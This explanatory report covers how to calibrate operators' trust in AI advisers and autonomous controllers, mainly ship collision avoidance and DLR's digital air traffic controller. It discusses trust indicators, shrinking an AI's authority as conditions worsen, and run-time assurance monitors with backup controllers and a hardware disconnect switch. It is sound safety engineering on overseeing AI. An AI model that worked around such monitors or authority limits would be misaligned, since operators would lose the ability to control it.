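Reducing false flags can delay real warnings. In an invented example, engineers set the threshold so that 1% of familiar radar pictures exceed it. The radar produces 1,200 pictures an hour, one every 3 seconds, so the officer would get about 12 false flags an hour. If the display waited for three flags in a row, and the pictures were independent, false flags would fall to about one every five weeks of continuous running. Successive pictures of the same rain are far from independent, so the real number would be higher. Waiting for three flags would also delay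 the warning until 6 seconds after the first unfamiliar picture.

In the Solent, a detector with data on the usual speeds of ships would probably have flagged a contact at 100 knots. A simple rule that almost no ship moves that fast would have flagged it too. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are more useful for combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a new type of fishing buoy in a heavy swell.

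An AI may correctly handle an unfamiliar input, such as a new kind of ship. It can also misread a familiar one. If a patch of rain produces the same echo as small boats did in the training data, the detector will not flag it. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that the AI has read the scene correctly.

### Disagreement between independent sources

Another check is to compare two accounts of the same thing. If the radar shows a contact where the camera shows open water, at least one of them is wrong or cannot see. For measurements such as range, the software can test whether the gap is larger than ordinary error would produce:

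*d* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors. Suppose the radar shows a contact at 1.00 nautical miles, with a typical error of 0.02, and the contact's own transmission gives 1.10, with a typical error of 0.01. Then *d* is 0.10 / 0.022, or about 4.5. Values above 3 are rare when both sources are working normally, so the officer has reason to check the sources.

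The test depends on the sources having separate causes of error, which the two positions on the *Royal Majesty* did not have. Schmitz and Braun (2025), in *Trust your MUM*, interviewed 21 potential operators of an autonomous underwater vehicle, and some wanted essential equipment in duplicate or triplicate. Duplicates protect against breakdowns but less so against misreadings, because two identical radars will lose the same small boat in the same rain.

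Developers can also train several AI models and compare their answers. Suppose two models each choose wrongly between "turn" and "hold course" in 10% of cases.

| | Errors independent | Half of each model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 5.6% |

When the models share errors, they agree more often, but the answer they agree on is more than four times as likely to be wrong. Models trained on the same data are likely to share many errors, so a maker should measure the overlap before treating agreement as confirmation.

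Disagreement also doesn't show which source is right. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) addresses this problem for groups of autonomous systems by pooling their beliefs, taking account of each system's quality, to judge whether the group's statements about its surroundings are correct. Ships could in principle pool their observations in the same way. On a dark bridge with only two sources, it is more practical to show the officer the disagreement and a bearing to look along.

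### Prediction sets with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, chosen so that the set omits the right answer no more often than a stated rate. Unlike Searle's levels, it comes with an error rate that someone can test.

Suppose the AI classifies contacts as fishing vessels, motor vessels, buoys or rain, and assigns a probability to each answer. The maker takes 99 contacts that were not used in training and whose true identity is known, records the probability the AI assigned to the correct answer for each, and ranks these 99 figures from highest to lowest. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th figure, which might be 0.25. For each new contact, the system then displays every answer with a probability of at least 0.25.

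On a clear evening, the AI gives contact 12 a 93% chance of being a fishing vessel, and the set contains only that answer. In heavy rain, it gives 52% to a fishing vessel, 31% to a motor vessel, 14% to rain and 3% to a buoy, and the set becomes "fishing vessel or motor vessel". The two may call for different manoeuvres, so the officer knows to find out which type of vessel it is.

The reasoning behind the 10% is short. If the new contact is of the same kind as the 99, the probability that the AI gives to its right answer is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 90 is 90%, and in those cases the set includes the right answer. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly overconfident. In general, with *n* known cases and an error rate of α, the threshold is the figure at position

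*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. If *k* is larger than *n*, the system has to display every possible answer. An error rate of 10% therefore needs at least 9 known cases, and one of 1% needs at least 99. A lower rate also makes the sets larger. At 1%, the set for contact 12 might include rain as well, and a set with all four answers would only tell the officer that the system doesn't know.

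Like a calibrated confidence figure, the guarantee holds only on average across all contacts. Makers therefore need a separate threshold for each condition, and enough known cases in each.

The guarantee weakens further when conditions shift. Suppose the ship reaches a fishing ground full of wooden boats, which return a faint echo. The right answer scored at least the threshold of 0.25 for 90 of the 99 known contacts, but does so for only 75 in 100 here. The sets now omit the right answer a quarter of the time, while the screen still shows an error rate of one in ten. The method itself can't detect the change. Some versions adjust the threshold after each error, but someone has to discover the errors. It makes sense to pair prediction sets with a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and to withdraw the stated rate when the detector flags one.

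### Recent errors in each condition

A company can also keep a running record of how often recommendations were sound, sorted by weather, traffic and type of decision. It would combine recent results with those from testing, giving less weight to older cases. Suppose 45 of 50 recommendations were sound when the makers tested the system in heavy rain, and 12 of the 20 that the crew could check this month. Counting each test case as half a case gives

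(22.5 + 12) / (25 + 20) = 77%

This is well below the 90% from testing, but 20 cases are few. A true rate between about 40% and 80% could easily have produced 12 sound recommendations out of 20, so the drop might reflect a difficult month or a serious fault. Giving the test cases half weight is also a judgement. Full weight would have given 81%.

The record includes only errors that somebody finds. A crew can often check whether a contact was a vessel, but not whether a rejected manoeuvre would have worked. Officers are also more likely to investigate advice that looked strange, which could make the system seem worse than it is. Unnoticed errors in plausible advice, meanwhile, are recorded as successes. To get an unbiased record, the company would have to review a random sample of recommendations afterwards, using the stored radar and camera data.

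### Learning from outcomes when to rely on the AI

A more ambitious method learns directly from past outcomes whose answer to accept. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, build an indicator with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options, receives a reward, and learns which options earn the highest rewards in which circumstances.

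For each decision, the indicator takes in the facts of the case, the AI's answer, the person's answer and the team's provisional decision where these are available. It then estimates which answer would earn the highest reward. It marks opinions that match this answer as ones to trust and the rest as ones not to trust. When the outcome is known, the algorithm updates its estimates.

One of the three algorithms they tried, called LinUCB, scores each option *o* as

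θₒᵀ**x** + √(**x**ᵀ**A**ₒ⁻¹**x**)

The list **x** describes the case. The first term predicts the reward from that list, using weights θₒ learned from earlier cases. The second is a bonus that is larger when the algorithm has less experience of the option in similar cases. **A**ₒ records that experience. In an invented example, "turn" has a predicted reward of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.05, while "hold course" has 0.60 and 0.20. The totals are 0.75 and 0.80, so the algorithm picks "hold course", the option it has tested less. This kind of experiment is useful for choosing which news articles to show readers, but a ship's officer should not receive advice because it is poorly tested. A maker could remove the bonus at sea, or subtract it from the predicted reward instead of adding it.

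Henrique and Santos also propose measuring miscalibrated trust as the reward that perfect decisions would have earned minus the reward the team earned. This is easy to compute afterwards, but it treats an officer's trust as miscalibrated even if the officer sensibly followed good advice and was unlucky.

They applied the indicator to recorded decisions from three earlier experiments. In one, 1,169 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. In another, 1,096 people estimated the risk that released defendants would violate the terms of their release. In the third, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from 504 videos. The table converts some of the results into a common form. The results are averaged over 100 runs with the cases in shuffled order.

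| | Speed dating, high-agreement group (% correct) | Defendants, AI shown after first estimate (average score out of 100) | Bowel lesions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 2,400 | 11,000 | 8,619 |
| AI alone | 70 | 60 | 87 |
| Person with AI | 64 | 58 | 85 |
| Indicator: LinUCB | 94 | 66 | 90 |
| Indicator: decision tree | 40 | 68 | 75 |
| Indicator: neural network | 78 | 50 | 96 |

The endoscopists alone were right 80% of the time. The best algorithm beat both the AI and the team in every column. Henrique and Santos put the gains at 10 to 38%, which roughly matches the best algorithm's lead over the AI alone.

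These gains may have little to do with learning when to trust. In all three speed-dating groups of the first experiment, the AI was right in exactly 70% of cases and the decision tree in exactly 40%, which suggests that participants all saw the same small set of cases. If so, the algorithm could learn the right answer to a case from one participant and repeat it for the next. Each of the 504 bowel lesions was diagnosed about 17 times, so recognising repeated cases may have helped there too. It would not help an officer, whose next encounter will be new.

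The defendants' results raise a different doubt. The decision tree's total was the same in all 100 runs, even though shuffling changes what an algorithm learns and when. The total was also an exact multiple of 100, as it would be if the algorithm gave every defendant the same extreme estimate, such as no risk at all. Such estimates would have beaten the team without distinguishing good advice from bad.

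No algorithm was best throughout, and a poor choice made decisions worse. On the bowel lesions, the decision tree did worse than the endoscopists on their own. A company would have to choose the algorithm by testing candidates on earlier or simulated cases, which would also give the algorithm data to start from on its first night in service.

Henrique and Santos acknowledge that the method assumes immediate and accurate outcomes. Laboratory tasks provide such outcomes, but collision avoidance mostly does not. Henrique and Santos did not show the indicator to anyone making a decision, so its effect on people is unknown. The indicator is in effect a second AI adviser, so the officer would also need to judge how far to rely on it.

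### Choosing and combining the methods

The methods fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to use several together.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | How fast it reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment levels | Monitored signals and experts' tables | Misreadings by healthy equipment | Seconds after a signal changes |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Training data and a tested threshold | Misreadings of familiar-looking inputs | One or a few radar pictures |
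| Disagreement | Sources with separate causes of error | Errors that the sources share | Seconds, if both sources cover the contact |
| Prediction sets | Known cases from present conditions | A shift since the maker collected them | At once for each set; the error rate stays out of date until new known cases arrive |
| Error records | Outcomes sorted by condition | Sudden changes and undiscovered errors | Weeks or months |
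| Contextual bandit | Prompt, accurate outcomes and, for some uses, the operator's own answer | Situations unlike past cases | At once for each case, but it learns only as outcomes arrive |

The simplest way to combine the machinery's status with the interpretation of the scene is to treat the interpretation as another function in Searle's scheme. At ten past three, the officer's machinery might be at level 4 while the interpretation is at level 2, because the radar shows contact 12, the camera doesn't, and the prediction set has two answers. Under the minimum rule, the overall level is 2. The rain may have caused all three signs, so a formula that multiplied them as if they were independent could count it three times. The display should also give the reason for the level, such as "Level 2: camera does not confirm contact 12".

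Live evidence cannot establish very low failure rates. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) adopts limits from car safety that range from 1,000 dangerous failures per billion operating hours down to 10. At the stricter limit, a ship running continuously would average one dangerous failure in about 11,000 years, so a few voyages without one are almost no evidence that it meets the limit. Evidence for rates this low has to come from design and testing, and the live parameter can only show that something has changed.

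The same framework includes a time to alert, the delay allowed before a monitor must give a warning. One of Schmitz and Braun's interviewees thought a two-second delay could cause a collision in a canal. If the officer in the strait has 80 seconds to act and needs 60 to check the advice, the parameter has to drop within 20 seconds of the advice appearing. A display that waits for three unfamiliar radar pictures can meet that limit, but one that averages the last minute of evidence may still show level 4 when she has to decide.

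## Changing the AI's authority when conditions change

A fall in the trust parameter helps the officer only if something changes as a result, such as her checking more of the advice herself or the ship's software reducing what the AI may do. Suppose her company has bought the version of the collision-avoidance system that can also steer. On a clear night in open water, the system is turning the ship by itself while she supervises, and it starts to rain.

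A supervisory loop links the trust parameter to the authority level. On the bridge, its five steps might go like this:

1. The parameter falls. The camera loses three contacts in the rain, and the level drops from 4 to 2.
2. The operator learns why. A tone sounds and the display reads "Level 2: camera does not confirm contacts 9, 12 and 14".
3. Authority narrows. The system stops turning the ship by itself. It proposes each turn and waits for the officer's consent.
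4. A safe fallback takes over if needed. If she does not respond and a contact comes too close, a much simpler program turns the ship away and wakes the master.
5. Authority returns only on stated evidence. The rain has stopped, the camera and radar have agreed on every contact for ten minutes, and the officer consents.

"Stated" evidence is evidence written down before the voyage. A return to level 4 is not enough to restore the system's authority, because a signal can recover temporarily while the fault remains. After a fall towards level 0, Searle would allow no autonomy until people have understood and resolved the problem. If only the master may restore the system's authority, he can put the required evidence in his standing orders so that the officer doesn't have to wake him after every rain shower.

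The second step is easiest when simple rules control the authority level, because the rule that triggers a change also explains it. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for air traffic controllers that adjusts how much it does. It rates the traffic, the task load and the controller's mental state as low, medium or high, both now and in the near future. The six ratings can combine in 729 (3⁶) ways, too many for anyone to learn. The designers condensed them into a decision tree with at most about four questions to answer before the level of automation is raised, lowered or kept the same. The answers serve as a short explanation, such as that traffic is about to increase.

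### What each trust level permits

Searle outlines what should happen as trust in a ship's system falls. At first, the system runs by itself and the operator sees a brief summary. Next, the display highlights anomalies and their likely effects, and the system asks for confirmation before it acts. When trust is near level 0, the operator sees all the information and performs every task. Searle also proposes an exclusion zone around the ship that widens as trust falls. The table applies his outline to his five trust levels for a ship in open water, using invented distances.

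| Level | Authority | Information shown | Exclusion zone (radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Steers; the officer can override | Brief summary | 0.5 nautical miles |
| 3 | Announces each turn, then makes it unless she vetoes it | Summary, plus whatever is below its best | 0.75 miles |
| 2 | Proposes each turn and waits for consent | The anomalies, what they affect and how | 1 mile |
| 1 | Advises only; the officer steers | All readings, with the anomalies marked | 1.5 miles |
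| 0 | None | All readings | 2 miles, and the ship leaves the traffic |

Searle warns that, at level 0, an attempt to take control from the system may fail. The officer therefore needs a switch that disconnects the system from the rudder without going through the system's own software.

The display shows the least at level 4, which is a weakness if the level is wrong. A brief summary would have hidden the Solent vessel's mistake about the helicopter. A safer display would vary the detail about machinery but always show how the system has classified each contact.

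The exclusion zone has a different problem, which is that a shipping lane may not have enough space if every ship needs a larger zone at once. In Searle's example, one ship's self-assessed trust level falls, its zone grows, and nearby ships detect this and give it more room. That works for a fault aboard one ship, but heavy rain lowers the level of every ship in the lane. A lane two miles wide has room for five ships abreast at half a mile apart, but only three at a mile apart. The ships would have to slow down and string out before the rain reached them.

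### Setting the threshold

The table does not explain why the system should lose the right to steer at level 2 and keep it at level 3. That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *L* be the cost of following wrong advice, *R* the cost of rejecting right advice, and *p* the probability that the advice is right. Following it costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and rejecting it costs *pR*. Following is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *pR*, which is the same as

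*p* > *L* / (*L* + *R*)

Suppose that in open water a wrong turn is nine times as bad as a needless refusal. With *L* = 9 and *R* = 1, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. In crowded water a wrong turn is more likely to end in a collision, so *L* might be 49, which raises the threshold to 49/50, or 0.98. Advice that is 95% likely to be right is therefore worth following in open water but not in crowded water. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *R*, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a collision.

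The formula assumes that rejecting the advice is fairly safe. If the ship is already on a collision course and the officer has no better idea, rejecting a correct turn may do as much harm as making a wrong one. Then *L* equals *R*, the threshold is 0.5, and she should take the more likely answer.

She can also check the advice if there is time. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and costs *K* in time and attention. Following without a check is then cheaper only when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *K*, or

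*p* > 1 − *K*/*L*

If *K* is 0.3, advice is worth following unchecked when its probability of being right is above about 0.967 in open water or 0.994 in crowded water. Advice with a probability below 0.3 is not worth checking either, because the expected loss from rejecting it is smaller than the loss from checking it. Anything in between is worth checking. When there is no time to check, the lower thresholds for following advice apply, which are 0.90 in open water and 0.98 in crowded water.

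### From a level to a probability

Searle's levels cannot be used in these formulas because they only rank states. Level 3 is better than level 2, but by an unknown amount. Searle averages the scores, which treats the steps as equal without showing that they are. Dividing 3 by 4 gives 0.75, but this is not the probability that a recommendation made at level 3 is right.

The company must first count how many recommendations turned out to be sound at each level, separately for each kind of water. The results might look like this:

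| Level | Sound in open water | Above 0.90? | Sound in crowded water | Above 0.98? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | Yes | 98.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 94% | Yes | 91% | No |
| 2 | 86% | No | 74% | No |
| 1 | 60% | No | 45% | No |

At level 3, the system may keep turning the ship in open water unless the officer vetoes it, but in crowded water it needs her consent. A single table of authority for the whole voyage would give the system either too little authority in open water or too much in crowded water.

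Strict thresholds need a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that more than 90% of recommendations at some level are sound, the company needs 29 in a row without an error. To be as confident that more than 98% are sound, it needs 149 in a row without an error, or 236 with one error. These counts assume independent cases, and fifty recommendations from the same rainy night should count as closer to one case than to fifty. Until the company has enough cases from crowded water, it has no basis for letting the system steer there at any level.

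### Who changes the authority level

Veyrié and colleagues distinguish adaptable automation, in which the operator changes what the system may do, from adaptive automation, in which the system makes the change. In a hybrid, either can make the change under agreed rules. In one common hybrid, the system proposes a change and the operator consents.

The best reason to leave the choice to operators is that they have information the software lacks. An air traffic controller may be holding back an instruction to keep her options open, waiting for a pilot to repeat a message, or settling a transfer with the next sector. An assistant that took over a routine task at that moment could disrupt a plan it had no data on. An operator who makes the change herself also knows which tasks are hers and which are the assistant's. The drawback is that she has to notice when a change is needed, and the officers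 of the *Royal Majesty* failed to notice.

Adaptive automation can respond within seconds to a signal the operator has missed, even when she is too busy to change the setting herself. But its triggers can be wrong, and if she misses the announcement of a change, she may think the AI is steering when neither of them is. Asking for her consent prevents this confusion and lets her stop a mistaken change. It also interrupts her at the busiest time, and after approving many sensible proposals she may approve the next one without reading it.

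Experiments have not settled which arrangement is best. In the summer of 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested two arrangements with 19 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator (DLR, 2025). A display divided tasks between the pilot and the assistance systems. In one version, the pilot had to agree to each change in the division of tasks, while in the other, changes took effect automatically. In its initial results, DLR reported that the display can support a pilot flying alone, but gave no figures comparing the versions. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because the version that required consent also offered several solutions to a problem, while the automatic one offered a single solution to accept or reject.

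The assistant that Veyrié and colleagues designed has three modes. In the first it only monitors and informs. In the second it offers to take over a task and waits for approval. In the third it takes over the task, tells the controller and gives her a few seconds to veto. It may handle only routine tasks, and whether an action is routine depends on its purpose. For example, it may suggest a speed change to smooth traffic flow, but speed changes to keep two aircraft apart are left to the controller. The evidence for the design comes from workshops in which eight experienced controllers and five students commented on sketches and prototypes. The workshops did not measure how the assistant affects controllers' work. Veyrié and colleagues leave that to a separate paper from the same project, which reports preliminary user tests.

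Its triggers also work in the opposite direction from the ship's. The assistant does more when the controller is overloaded, while the ship's supervisory loop has the AI do less when it becomes less trustworthy. These two rules conflict in a squall, because the officer has more to do and the radar is worse. The rule based on trustworthiness should take priority. The AI can still take over work that the rain does not affect, such as the log and routine radio reports, and the officer can slow the ship to gain time for the rest.

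A sensible arrangement is to let the system reduce its own authority to steer without consent, provided that the officer has time to take over, but to require consent before it regains that authority. A mistaken reduction then creates some extra work, but the system can't regain authority by mistake unless a person also makes an error.

### The German Aerospace Center's digital controller

DLR has also built a system with far more authority than an adviser. Two air traffic controllers normally share a sector, or block of airspace. DLR wants one person to manage a sector in upper airspace with its Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC). *Cost-Effectiveness of the “Digital Air Traffic Controller”* (Engel, Jung and Wozny, 2025) reports that DIRC can guide a flight through the sector and detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft without approval for each action. It can also alert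 the human controller to events that need immediate action.

The human controller can take over an aircraft at any time, and DIRC can ask for help when it judges that a flight is becoming too complex for it to handle safely, for example because the flight is entering a congested area. *Synergies in the Skies* (Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues, 2025) proposes the complexity of the airspace as one indicator of how well a digital controller grasps the situation. *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* (Tyburzy, Jameel and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen that shows the aircraft under DIRC's control and the commands it has issued, with an area where DIRC asks for approval or hands an aircraft over.

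*LOKI* (Bruder, Schulze Kissing and colleagues, 2024) outlines the series of workshops in which DLR developed the system with controllers. In *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues tested two screen designs with four controllers and six other experts. DIRC handled all flights above flight level 365, roughly 36,500 feet, and the human handled those below. The participants liked having a clear boundary but found it awkward in an emergency, when an aircraft may have to descend through it at once. In complicated situations they preferred to guide the aircraft themselves.

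Each participant also answered a request from DIRC and then looked back at a picture of the traffic in which something had changed. They noticed the change in 63% of cases with one design and 67% with the other, and took about 14 seconds to do so. The study used still images and did not include a comparison with people who had not been interrupted, so DIRC's requests may not have caused the missed changes or the delay. Even so, a controller who has just answered a request may need time to catch up on the rest of the sector.

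Engel and colleagues report that one controller handled up to 80% of a sector's maximum traffic with DIRC's support, but Böhm and colleagues attribute that figure to an earlier set of assistance tools. They say those tools created so much extra work that DLR developed the digital controller in response. Later, DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reported that European controllers working with DIRC had safely handled up to 125% of a sector's declared capacity. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) gives the same figure and describes the tests as simulations. Neither DLR account gives the number of controllers or describes what happened when DIRC returned aircraft to them.

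An AI failure becomes harder to cover as the capacity grows. Suppose a sector with a limit of 60 flights an hour runs at 125%, or 75 flights. If DIRC fails and one person with good tools can manage 80% of the limit, or 48 flights, the other 27 have nobody to guide them. Even two people would be over their limit. DLR expects the system to reduce the need for controllers, and Engel and colleagues estimate savings of up to €560 million a year in Europe, but a second controller who has gone to another sector cannot help. How much traffic a sector accepts should therefore depend on what the remaining people and equipment could handle if the AI stopped, at least until other sectors can divert the surplus.

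### Power grids and railways

Mussi and colleagues describe two kinds of action that power grid operators take. Operators plan preventive actions when they can foresee an overload or when a remedy takes a long time to work, and they take remedial actions in real time with equipment that responds quickly. The same distinction suits changes in an AI's authority. Today, grid engineers mostly test remedies by hand in simulations, but the industry proposes an AI assistant that would recommend remedies and learn from operators' responses.

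If a storm is due at six o'clock and the AI assistant has processed data from few storms, operators can reduce its authority at five, while the control room is calm. This preventive change gives them an hour to study the grid before they have to act without the assistant. A remedial change, made only after the assistant's recommendations start to fail, would leave them to take over during the storm without that preparation. A ship's officer can likewise use a weather forecast to decide when to reduce an assistant's authority.

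On railways, a dispatcher's decision about one train affects many others for hours, because they share tracks and platforms. Mussi and colleagues describe an AI that would reschedule trains by itself under supervision. If a supervisor switched it off in the middle of a disruption, dispatchers would take over a half-finished plan, with some trains already on new routes and others waiting for them. Such a system should therefore keep an up-to-date list of the changes it has committed to and the steps it planned next. Mussi and colleagues are setting out a research agenda and report no trials of either idea.

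### How the loop fails

When the parameter hovers around a threshold, the AI's authority can change repeatedly. Suppose the estimated chance of sound advice, minute by minute, is 92, 89, 91, 88, 91, 89, 92, 95, 96 and 95%. With a single threshold at 90%, the system loses or regains the right to steer six times in ten minutes, and the officer can no longer be sure who is steering. The solution is to use separate thresholds for lowering and raising authority, which engineers call hysteresis. If the system loses the right to steer below 90% and regains it only after three consecutive readings of at least 94%, its authority changes only twice, in the second and tenth minutes.

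The gap between the thresholds for lowering and restoring authority should lie entirely above the break-even point. If authority fell only at 86%, it would switch back and forth less often, but the system would keep steering when following it does more harm than good. Veyrié and colleagues use separate thresholds and also require a condition to last for a minimum time before the mode changes. Their design waits at least as long to reduce automation as to increase it. For a parameter that measures trustworthiness, authority should instead fall quickly and return slowly.

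A more dangerous failure is to hand control back when the operator is least able to cope. Conditions that make a task harder for an AI tend to make it harder for a person too, so handovers will cluster at difficult moments unless designers prevent it. For example, the air traffic assistant leaves its most active mode if it can no longer reliably estimate the controller's mental state, so a loose sensor could return tasks to her when traffic is heaviest. These tasks are routine, which limits the harm.

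Two instructors who reviewed the final prototype wanted much more notice than the designers had planned. They thought 5 seconds was far too short to veto an action and 10 or 15 would be better. They also wanted to be able to take a task back any time before the assistant started it, and to see mode changes about 5 minutes ahead. These are the views of only two people, though each had more than 15 years' experience.

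At sea, the company can calculate the latest acceptable moment for a handover. If the officer needs 60 seconds to check the situation and the turn takes 90, she must have control at least 150 seconds before the ships meet, when they are about 0.83 nautical miles apart at a closing speed of 20 knots. After that, the system has to finish the manoeuvre or pass it to the fallback. It is a warning sign if the log shows that each handover left less time than officers needed in trials.

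Operators may also override alarms to keep the system running. An officer who has a schedule to keep and has seen level 2 a dozen times without trouble has an incentive to mark the camera as "not needed" so the ship can keep steering itself. The log will show the same alarm dismissed watch after watch, or overrides that begin seconds after the AI's authority narrows. An override should therefore expire after an hour or at the end of the watch, and dismissing an alarm about the AI's view of its surroundings should not restore the AI's authority. If officers constantly override an alarm, the alarm may be at fault, and the company should find out why they override it before blaming them.

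Finally, operators may never have practised the fallback. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) summarises trials by the British defence laboratory Dstl, in which military advisers ran a simulated warship with about ten AI programs. The advisers knew the naval roles well but had little or no experience of the programs before a short training session, which Cooke and Tate attribute to scheduling pressure. A shipping company under the same pressure will train its officers to use the AI but not to work without it. The company can check whether its officers have practised by asking each one when she last took over from the system in rain and how long it took her.

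### Run-time assurance

The fallback can be an automated system instead of a person. In run-time assurance, a complex controller does the work while a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly stands by, ready to take over before the complex one can cause harm. Böhm and colleagues say that in air traffic control, too, a safe backup must be able to step in automatically after a malfunction.

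The arrangement has three parts besides the AI. A backup controller can do one thing reliably, such as turning the ship away from the nearest contact and slowing down. A switch connects either the AI or the backup to the rudder. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still keep the ship safe if it took over at the next check. The AI may steer as it likes until the monitor finds that the backup could not, and the switch then moves to the backup.

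The monitor must therefore act while there is still room to recover, well before the danger itself. Suppose it checks every 2 seconds, the switch and rudder take 3 seconds to respond, and the backup's turn takes 90 seconds to carry the ship clear. At a closing speed of *V* knots, with a range error of *e* miles, the switching distance is

*d* = *V*(2 + 3 + 90)/3600 + *e*

At 20 knots, with a possible error of 0.05 miles, this comes to about 0.58 miles. If the AI has not dealt with the contact by then, the backup turns the ship.

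Engineers can use this design without proving anything about the neural network, which may be impossible. They only have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, and these can be small enough to analyse completely. Railways have long relied on a similar safeguard, the interlocking, which controls points and signals and prevents conflicting routes from being set, whoever requests them. An AI that reschedules trains badly can therefore cause delays, but it cannot cause a collision by setting conflicting routes.

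Run-time assurance also guards against individual errors that the trust parameter cannot rule out. The parameter estimates how often the AI is right, so even at level 4, where errors are few, the next turn may be wrong. Whatever the AI's record, the monitor checks only whether the ship could still recover after this turn. It can also protect an officer who receives only advice, by marking any recommended turn from which the ship could not recover.

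If the monitor uses only the same radar as the AI, both will miss a wooden boat that the radar doesn't detect, so the monitor needs at least one other source with different weaknesses. The backup must also be safe wherever it might take over. Turning away from the nearest contact is a good rule in open water but may run the ship aground in a narrow channel, so the company may need a different backup for each kind of water, or none where no simple action is safe.

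Caution also has drawbacks. If the monitor is designed to allow for any other vessel turning towards the ship at any moment, the backup will take over several times an hour in a busy strait, and the officer will look for a way to disable it. But the monitor will sometimes act too late if its design relies on every vessel holding its course. The company has to choose which assumptions to use, test them against recorded traffic, and tell the officer what they are, because she will be on watch when another vessel doesn't behave as assumed.

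## Detecting and correcting misplaced trust during operation

Reducing an AI's authority does not by itself change how much the operator trusts it. Suppose rain has lowered the officer's system to level 2, where it proposes each turn and waits for her to approve it. If she approves every turn within two seconds, without looking at the radar, the ship will make much the same turns as before. Several research groups have therefore built software that estimates both the operator's trust and the system's trustworthiness, and acts when the two differ.

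An operator's trust is hard to estimate. Asking her about it interrupts her work, and bodily signals such as heart rate may reflect stress instead. The remaining evidence is her behaviour, which may not reflect her trust either. An operator who accepts ten recommendations in a row may have checked all ten and found them sound.

### The gap between two estimates

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a chatbot that computes both estimates while people work with it. They released the study in September 2026, and the name is short for Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust. With *H* for the estimate of the person's trust and *M* for the estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1,

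gap = *H* − *M*

A gap above a set threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero counts as under-trust. The researchers set the lowest threshold for legal tasks (0.06), which they considered riskiest, and higher ones for financial (0.07) and hiring tasks (0.08).

The human estimate comes mostly from what the person does with the chatbot's answers. If she has accepted *r* answers and rejected *s*, this part of the estimate is

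(*r* + 2*a*) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

where *a* is a starting assumption about her trust. With *a* at 0.5, seven acceptances and one rejection give 8/10, or 0.80. Her own ratings, such as how reliable and predictable she found each answer, supply about 15% of the weight. The formula treats an answer she accepted after a careful check in the same way as one she accepted unread.

The machine estimate divides belief about the chatbot into three parts: trustworthy, untrustworthy, and undecided. *M* is the trustworthy part plus half of the undecided part. Each new piece of evidence changes the size of these parts. When evidence conflicts, the software splits the conflicting belief between the two sides in proportion to their strength, so that a long run of good answers can't hide one serious flaw. Under these rules, a flaw of maximum severity lowers a starting estimate of 0.925 to about 0.73.

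Hidden experimenters altered some of the participants' requests, without their knowledge, to make the chatbot answer badly, or to make it correct or explain an answer. The experimenters also recorded each change as good or bad evidence and chose its severity, so the software did not find the flaws itself. The 15 participants, five for each kind of task, produced 144 recorded steps in total.

### One session, step by step

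One participant without legal training worked on the legal tasks, where the threshold was 0.06. These are the main steps of the session.

| Step | What happened | Human estimate | Machine estimate | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session began | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Under-trust |
| 3 | An experimenter introduced a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 | Under-trust |
| 4 | The participant reported more trust | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Over-trust |
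| 5 | An experimenter introduced another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Over-trust |
| 6 | The participant's reaction to that flaw arrived | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Over-trust |
| 8 | The chatbot corrected its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 | Well calibrated |
| 9 | The participant found an inconsistency in the correction | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 | Under-trust |
| 10 | An explanation had accompanied the previous answer | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 | Well calibrated |

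The gap of 0.384 at step 5 is partly due to the order of recording, because the experimenter marked the machine down before the participant had seen the flawed answer. Once the participant had seen it, the gap shrank to 0.158, which is a fairer measure of over-trust. Similarly, if software on a ship lowered the machine estimate as soon as the rain started, it would record over-trust before the officer could have reacted.

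Step 9 is more worrying. The participant noticed something wrong with the corrected answer and trusted the chatbot less, which seems reasonable. But the software classified this doubt as under-trust because the experimenter had already counted the correction as good evidence.

### What moved the two estimates

The human estimate of trust did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws the experimenters introduced. The participants may have missed those flaws, or noticed them and considered them minor.

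During over-trust, the screen showed a standing warning to verify the output because the system could make mistakes. With this warning alone, the human estimate did not change on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. The wording was always the same and did not point to anything specific.

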